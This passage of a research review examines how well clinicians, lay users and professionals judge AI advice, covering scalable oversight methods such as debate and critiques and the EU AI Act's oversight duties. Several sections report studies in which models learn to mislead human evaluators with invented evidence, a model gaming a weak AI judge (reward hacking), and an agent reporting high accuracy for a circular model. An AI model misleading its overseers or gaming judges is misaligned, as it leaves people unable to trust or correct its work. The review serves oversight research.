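| Doctors' accuracy before AI advice | 64% | 64% |
| Doctors' accuracy after AI advice | 75% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the AI advice | 86% | 79% |

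(The counts in the eardrum study imply a final accuracy of 70%, not 75%, so one of its tables seems to contain an error.)

The dermatologists mostly under-relied on the AI. They knew it was about 80% accurate, and always following it would have raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points, but they gained one point. The doctors who examined eardrums relied on the AI far more and gained more from it, but they gave up over half of their right answers when it was wrong.

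Neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong. In both studies, doctors who disagreed with the AI switched at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The doctors in the eardrum study improved because the AI was right about most photographs, not because they picked out its better suggestions. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists did move further towards right ratings than wrong ones, but the difference was tiny and seldom changed the verdict.

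This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the cases the AI got wrong were harder. Without AI, participants in the eardrum study judged 41% of those photographs correctly and 67% of the others. For skin lesions the figures were 51% and 67%, although the researchers had picked the five lesions at random. A doctor who is right about a hard case may be partly guessing, and so may easily abandon the answer.

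With AI advice, doctors examining eardrums were right 83% of the time when the AI was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 58 points. But 26 of those points were there before the doctors saw any advice, because the cases the AI got wrong were also harder for them. Harder cases could also explain some of the gap among the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

The difference between 51% and 10% is partly due to how the experiments worked. The dermatologists saw their first rating on a slider and decided whether to move it, which makes it easy to leave an answer alone. The other doctors had to answer again from scratch. When the AI agreed with their correct answer, they switched to a wrong one 9% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the dermatologists. So some of their apparent responses to AI advice were probably inconsistency in their own answers.

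The scoring was also strict, because a rating for a malignant lesion counted as correct only if it was above 60. A dermatologist who started at 20 and saw an AI rating of 80 had to move to at least 61, about 68% of the way, to count as having taken the advice. But the average shift was only about 10% of the way to the AI's rating, so most of the under-reliance was real.

### What trust and experience changed

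Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right, but also more likely to abandon a right answer when it was wrong. Persuading these dermatologists to trust the AI more would probably have raised their accuracy, because they followed its advice so rarely, but it would not have made them better at noticing its mistakes.

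More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI slightly less. With AI, accuracy improved by about one point both for them and for dermatologists with five years of experience or less. Dermatologists' confidence in their first answer didn't change the link between trust and reliance.

For eardrums, the effect of experience depends on how one measures it:

| Participants | AI right: accuracy before and after | AI wrong: accuracy before and after |
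| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong AI advice misled less experienced doctors more often. The relative losses support this, since students lost half of their accuracy and the most experienced doctors about a third. In percentage points, however, the most experienced doctors lost slightly more (20, compared with 18 for students) because they had more right answers to lose. They remained the most accurate group throughout. The AI was wrong on only three photographs, so the exact figures don't mean much.

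Advice can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. In the eardrum study, average confidence rose from 4.0 to 4.3 out of 6 when the AI was right and stayed at 3.2 when it was wrong. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms. Some said they changed the category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. The main reason they gave for changing only their confidence was that they trusted the AI over their own judgement.

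### A real tool with many errors

In most of these experiments, the advice came from the researchers, but Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, used a real AI system that looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. It had done well on laboratory images, but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. The 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who took part saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the system, and then its yes-or-no verdict.

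| Participants | AI right: accuracy before and after | AI wrong: accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

The qualified radiographers gained slightly more from right advice than the students did and lost less from wrong advice. Students also reported changing their minds more often after the verdict, in 33% of cases compared with 19% for the qualified group. Ideally, expertise would produce this pattern, but the difference in accuracy between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Each participant judged only three examinations, 43% of them on a phone, and the students' unaided accuracy of 50% was no better than guessing.

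In this study, the AI tended to fail on examinations that people found easier. Before seeing its output, participants were right about 62% of the examinations it got wrong and 49% of those it got right. In the eardrum and skin studies, the AI tended to fail on cases that people found harder. People are much more likely to catch a system's mistakes when it fails on cases they find easy.

Trust fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, although nobody told participants which verdicts were wrong. They may have noticed errors when heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the bone or verdicts contradicted what they could plainly see. Otherwise, the heatmaps didn't help much. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell after the heatmap and rose again after the verdict.

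### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Even someone who can't judge advice when they receive it might learn from the outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians do this. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

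The classification was meaningless. In an experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In another experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless.

| Experiment and label | Gave the drug to | Judged its effectiveness as | True effectiveness |
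| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "barely sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "barely sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By influencing whom the physicians treated, the label limited what they could learn. A physician who treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients left only about three of them untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. In the other experiment, a typical physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the useless drug, which looks like success unless one compares it with how often untreated patients recovered.

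That can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in the experiment with the useless drug had enough evidence to see that it did nothing. They left 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and most of those patients recovered, yet the physicians still judged the drug moderately effective.

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier among members of the public, using labels that they didn't attribute to AI. Medical training apparently gave no protection, but it also had little chance to. The disease was invented, so the physicians couldn't draw on what they knew, and the task was really one of comparing rates. It was also reasonable to assume that a classification system had been tested on more than 60 patients. This might excuse giving more of the drug to one group, but not the belief that a useless drug worked. (The physicians' attitudes to AI and their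 ratings of the system's reliability made no measurable difference to how they used the drug.)

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

Over-reliance is harder to measure in lay users because they often have no first answer to keep or give up. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache, for example, may have no diagnosis in mind. Studies of the public therefore tend to measure the quality of people's final decisions, or whether they say they would follow the advice.

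In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than people using their usual sources.

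Under-reliance explains only part of this gap. Some users didn't adopt a correct suggestion, but others never received one because they left out symptoms the model needed. The models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a chatbot that is accurate when given a complete description may still serve people poorly if they don't know which symptoms matter.

Medical expertise didn't close a similar gap in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why, though the trial paper suggests that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

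In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 non-experts to judge answers to medical questions. Some came from doctors on an online health platform. Others came from a language model, and physicians had labelled these as high or low in accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers were AI-generated. They considered the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them as to follow the doctors' advice.

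The participants weren't ill, and it is easier to say you would follow advice than to follow it. Still, nothing in their ratings suggests that they would have resisted the inaccurate answers. Lay people do better when they can check something. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where participants could open the evidence with one click, non-experts followed right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. These non-experts separated right from wrong advice more clearly than the dermatologists did, although the measures differ because nobody recorded what the non-experts believed beforehand.

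### Whether AI literacy helps

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy were more confident and less accurate in judging their own performance when using ChatGPT. AI literacy is a general understanding of what AI systems can do and how to use them, and requires much less knowledge than AI expertise. In the study, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school entrance test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points.

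Participants rated their own AI literacy, which weakens the finding. People who rate their knowledge of AI highly may also rate their test performance highly, whatever they know. The result is a reason not to treat self-declared AI literacy as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their own performance.

There is little evidence on the effects of actual training. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no planted errors. The course did not fully protect physicians from the errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

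*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), found little evidence on how knowledge of AI affects performance or trust. Knowledge of AI had no effect on performance in one study and a harmful effect in another. In a third, teaching clinicians about AI didn't change how much they trusted it.

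Knowledge of the subject may matter more here than knowledge of AI, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Even accurate information about the system isn't always enough, since the dermatologists knew the AI's overall accuracy and hardly used it.

### Why the results conflict

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Of ten studies that examined whether clinicians followed the AI's advice, five found that experts followed it less often and five found no clear relationship with expertise. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Expertise did not affect reliance consistently across these settings.

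The studies also define experts differently. Some compare specialists with other doctors, some compare doctors with students, and others only count years of experience. A doctor with twenty years in general practice may have seen fewer unusual eardrums than a young ear specialist. Calibration depends on whether people know enough about the case in front of them to notice wrong advice. By that standard, nobody was a medical expert on the disease Vinas and colleagues invented, and the qualified radiographers, who were 57% accurate without help, were hardly experts on the X-rays they saw.

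Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and twelve used simulated advice. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the advice is wrong, but the simulated errors may not resemble those of a real system. A real system may fail on blurred images, where a doctor would be cautious anyway, or on something so obvious that any doctor would overrule it. Explanations had mixed effects when the AI was wrong. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians' performance worse, and others in which explaining the wrong advice reduced trust in it.

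The AI's error rate can determine whether the same habit helps or harms. Suppose a radiologist gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right alone and follows a tool in half of their disagreements, regardless of which of them is right. If their errors are independent, 1,000 cases come out like this:

| Tool's accuracy | Radiologist wrong, tool right | Radiologist right, tool wrong | Radiologist's final accuracy |
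| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 140 | 240 | 75% |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 87.5% |

With the weaker tool, the radiologist corrects 70 errors and introduces 120, while the same behaviour with the stronger tool corrects 95 and introduces 20. The suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set were wrong 30% of the time, like the weaker tool's, so the experiment could show severe automation bias without implying that AI makes screening worse.

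A large trial of breast screening in Sweden suggests that radiologists can use AI without missing more cancers. According to Sánchez, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by a real AI system. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't measure how often they followed wrong advice. But cancers found between screenings, which would include many that both the radiologists and the AI had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76).

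## What oversight requires of the overseer

The radiologists in the Swedish trial could compare the AI's output with scans they knew how to read. Organisations can also assign reviewers who are much less able to judge a system's work. Their checks reduce errors only if they can tell wrong outputs from right ones.

Suppose a bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications and a reviewer can reverse any decision. With invented figures, the last two columns give the wrong decisions that remain after review, first for a system that gets 100 wrong and then for one that gets 20 wrong:

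| Reviewer | Reverses wrong decisions | Reverses right decisions | Left from 100 errors | Left from 20 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 20 |
| Reverses one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 180 | 116 |
| Has some ability | 50% | 5% | 95 | 59 |
| Has a lot of ability | 80% | 1% | 29 | 14 |

The third reviewer catches half of the errors but still nearly triples the number that the better system makes, because there are so many right decisions to reverse by mistake. Review lowers the number of errors only if:

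share of wrong decisions reversed ÷ share of right decisions reversed > right decisions ÷ wrong decisions

The right-hand side is 9 for the weaker system and 49 for the stronger one, so a reviewer who helped last year may do harm after an upgrade. (The rule counts all errors equally. If a false alarm costs only a second look at a scan, a reviewer can be worth having well below that ratio.)

### Authority and ability

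*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or its effects. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help. The other two conditions are self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive through a dull shift, and an intention to reduce the risk.

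A loan officer who can reverse any decision but sees only a score has causal power without epistemic access. A clerk who spots a mistake but can only report it to an inbox nobody reads has the opposite problem, as do outside evaluators who can't stop a release. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also lists authority separately from skill and adds that an intervention must be feasible at the time.

An organisation can give someone authority by changing a job description, but ability takes longer to acquire, and may be impossible to acquire if the system does the task better than anyone available. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations adopt many AI systems to avoid human error and then ask the same humans to catch the system's errors.

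On their account, a person is morally responsible for the outcome if and only if they meet the first three conditions. An overseer who had no way to detect an error therefore isn't to blame for missing it, even if the paperwork names them as the person in charge.

### Twenty professionals and a circular model

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent on a task with a trap in it. The participants included five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They all used GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and described their thinking aloud as they worked.

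The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. The dataset doesn't record who left, a gap mentioned in the instructions, so participants had to build a stand-in for that information. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions.

To see why this is circular, suppose the data include weekly working hours, and the agent labels everyone who works more than 50 hours as a leaver. It then trains a model to predict that label from weekly hours:

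| Employee | Weekly hours | Label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 56 | Leaves | Leaves | Stayed |
| B | 52 | Leaves | Leaves | Left |
| C | 41 | Stays | Stays | Left |
| D | 38 | Stays | Stays | Stayed |

The model matches every label, so the agent reports 100% accuracy. But the model has only learned the rule that produced the labels. It is right about two of the four people, and nobody could find that out from the dataset because it doesn't contain the last column. In the study, reported accuracy was about 90% or more for the agent's default solutions, which looks like success to anyone who doesn't ask where the label came from.

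Fifteen participants submitted work that included a trained model. Eleven of these models were circular, and none of the people who submitted them noticed.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-rated data-science skills and experience. After the task, the researchers scored each person's understanding of it, including what the label consisted of and whether the model was circular. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Two experts noticed or deliberately avoided the circularity, while no novice noticed it. Four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

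However, three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One of them handed it to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Among those who trained a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices produced a circular one. One more circular model from the experts would have made their rate higher than the novices'.

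People with a better understanding completed less of the work. The seven with the highest understanding completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. Two designers completed everything but scored zero for understanding, while a data scientist who understood everything completed only an eighth of the task. The time limit probably made this trade-off worse, since applicants who took the original test had several days. But an overseer at work may also have only half an hour, and finishing a meaningless analysis in that time is more dangerous than leaving the analysis unfinished.

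Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such tasks were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work wasn't measurably more complete or valid. Trust and expertise were also correlated in this group (0.51), and only one expert was distrustful, so the study can't separate their effects well.

Some participants tried to check the agent's work in ways that required no expertise. One had agents critique each other, and another asked whether the result met all the requirements. Both completed the whole task without catching the circularity in their model. A designer who read the output carefully said she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". Even the language model that helped the researchers grade sometimes missed the circularity, and human graders had to correct its grading.

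Participants also reviewed another analysis without AI. Most noticed errors that were plain from the text, such as a decision to leave out everyone who hadn't adopted the tool under study. But nobody noticed that the analysis presented near-zero correlations as meaningful, an error they could find only by comparing a claim with the numbers behind it.

These findings come from 20 people at one company doing one task with one agent, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses. Only eight of the participants were experts, and their scores varied widely. The published averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval of −9 to 67 points for the 29-point gap in understanding. The study is stronger evidence that professionals can overlook a fundamental flaw in finished-looking work than that experts do so less often.

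### Non-experts with a model's help

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One way to study it is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do about a subject, and researchers compare the non-experts' answers with those of experts. If the non-experts do well, the same method might work on questions that no expert can answer.

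In an encouraging early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can produce better answers than either the person or the model alone, even if the person detects no flaws in the model's reasoning. It stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

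Recchia and colleagues then chose questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects participants would know very little about. Their 192 participants answered four two-choice questions each, talked with an old OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
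| --- | --- |
| People alone | 55% |
| People after talking with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Talking with the model helped people, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting its first answer. Reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where an overseer is needed, though this finding was exploratory.

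The researchers examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together information from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions may not work against a newer model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

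A second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read the model's answer to each question and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Those with suggestions got 73% right, those without got 74%, and the model alone got 75%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

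### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so that the judge could follow an argument without being able to produce it.

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after debates than after hearing from a single adviser, called a consultant. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this held for human and AI judges when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues add that stronger consultants made judges less accurate in 2024 work by Khan and colleagues, because judges agreed with them more often.

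These results have two limits. In many of the experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge quotations from it. When Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in 2024, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with a consultant also favoured debate, because a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a worse adviser than most real systems.

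Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on human participants, without using a hidden text. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology. One pair, for example, disagreed about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that argued for one side, and chose again. The researchers also calculated what small groups would have decided after the debate if they had voted and the votes of more confident members had counted for more.

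| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy may be no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, which puts their true accuracy afterwards between about 48% and 68%. People who read debates ended up nine points ahead of those who questioned an adviser, but that gap could also be due to chance. The debate readers had started ten points behind, so some of their improvement may just have come from changing wrong guesses.

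The votes are more promising, and they suggest that several overseers should judge independently. When participants discussed a debate in groups, accuracy stayed at about 62%. Judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be chance. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume that debate will help the AI judges too.

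### Critiques

A simpler method is to have a model write a critique of an answer and let the judge read it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques sometimes described flaws that didn't exist.

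Elasky and colleagues studied AI judges that decided whether a stronger model had solved a programming or logic problem. In their version of debate, the critic could agree with the answer if it found nothing wrong. This helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the stronger model defend its answer. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

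In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but checking the critic's claims probably matters for human overseers too. An overseer who can't check a critique can't tell whether to believe it or the answer it criticises.

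A good critique can make checking easier by pointing to something specific. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the overseer can run the program on that input. In Ma and colleagues' task, a useful critique would have been that the label and the prediction both depend on weekly hours. Someone who knew little statistics could have confirmed this, and might then have asked why it mattered.

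### When training targets the judge

Besides encouraging sycophancy, training on people's approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small models. One answered questions about long texts, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved more of the output in both tasks, but the output was hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. For wrong programs, the approval rate rose by 18 percentage points.

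The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The researchers also trained the programming model on an imitation of how people checked programs rather than directly on human approval, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

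*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a similar trade-off in conversations about politics. When extra training made models more persuasive, it tended to make their claims less accurate.

AI judges can also approve answers that are convincing but wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school maths problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judge its own answers, and train on those it approved. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

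Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help, since it still approved 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to an answer of its own before using the one it was judging cut this to about 1%. Zhou explains why with a simple bound. If a judge answers independently and approves only answers that match its own, it approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake:

chance of approving a wrong answer ≤ 1 − accuracy of the judge's own answers

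Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems itself, so the bound was about 7%. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study were right 55% of the time on their own. If they had also committed to their own answers before judging the model's, they could have approved up to 45% of its wrong answers, and they would have rejected about 45% of its right ones. Committing to an answer first protects a competent overseer from a persuasive wrong answer, but it does little to protect someone who couldn't have answered the question.

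Debate might also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on maths problems against a weaker AI judge quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic also took part, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the model solved more problems. However, the critic could learn to mislead the judge if it had no limits placed on it.

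In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that many oversight methods break a difficult question into parts and assume that a person can judge each part clearly. But experts may disagree on some parts, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether a model is hiding its aims. The overseer would then need good judgement as well as knowledge, and nobody could check the verdict against a known right answer.

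### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires competent oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency that led clinicians to follow wrong advice.

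As adopted, Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. The Act therefore treats authority and ability as separate requirements, much as Sterz and colleagues do.

Neither duty applies yet. Under amendments adopted in July 2026, the obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact date as 2 December 2027, which replaces the original date of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the obligations start in August 2028.

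The amended Act also lets the European Commission limit some requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. In the text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, this power covers Article 14, which requires makers to make oversight possible, but not Article 26, which requires users such as hospitals to appoint competent overseers. A hospital might therefore still have to appoint an overseer for a device whose maker is exempt from part of Article 14.

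The duty in Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The 2024 version required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among those staff. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the new article requires no specific level of literacy, and KI-Campus notes in *EU AI Act* (2026) that employers needn't guarantee any individual's competence.

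The EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Someone can be AI literate in this sense and still be unable to tell whether a mammogram shows cancer. The literacy described in Article 4 therefore can't replace the competence that Article 26 requires of human overseers, which for most tasks would have to include domain expertise.

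Even a competent overseer may not know what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's fairness threshold. But selecting one more woman would close the gap, and the overseer or their supervisor may have to decide whether the result is unfair. The paper also raises the question of whether the provider's idea of fairness would bind the overseer.

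Article 26 doesn't specify how a deployer should establish that an overseer is competent. Sterz and colleagues cite Green's proposal that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to. A bank could gather such evidence by mixing decisions with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work. It would need to count the errors the reviewer caught and the correct decisions they reversed, and repeat the test whenever the system changed.

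## How expertise affects adoption

Most people decide for themselves whether to use AI, however well they can judge it. Those who understand AI might use it more because they know what it can do, or less because they know how it fails. Finding out which requires measuring use, trust, and optimism separately, where optimism means expecting AI to do more good than harm. For example, a radiologist could use an AI tool every day but distrust its scores and expect AI to ruin the profession.

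### AI experts and the American public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report the results:

| Share who | AI experts | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to affect the US positively over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
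| Feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Worry a lot about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Worry a lot about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public was, but they were at least as worried about accuracy and bias. Their optimism therefore doesn't seem to come from greater trust in AI output.

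Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the results describe only those who replied. These people work on AI, so they have an interest in its success, and some probably chose the field because they were already optimistic about it. They may also be right that AI will benefit them personally, even if the same isn't true for other people. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A difference in knowledge seems unlikely to explain that gap.

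Male experts were much more likely than female experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% versus 36%). The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) also shows large gaps between experts and the public on particular subjects. For example, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to improve medical care. Its figures on jobs match Pew's, so it is probably presenting the same two surveys, not new evidence.

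The public has since become more negative about AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The concerned outnumbered the excited by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser also lists a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll which, according to its title, found that Americans' use of AI is increasing while their views of it sour. The experts' answers date from 2024, so they can't show whether experts' views have soured too.

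### Risks and benefits in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI researchers with 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract says 1,110). Each person rated 15 developments from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. These are the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100:

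| Rating | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky for me personally | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts were less negative than the public but hardly enthusiastic. The averages depend heavily on which developments were listed, since some would alarm anyone. Compared with the public, the experts thought AI was more likely to favour certain groups of people and less likely to escape human control or destroy humanity.

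Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the groups weigh risks and benefits differently. Their equations, rescaled to match the table, are:

experts' overall rating = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public's overall rating = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

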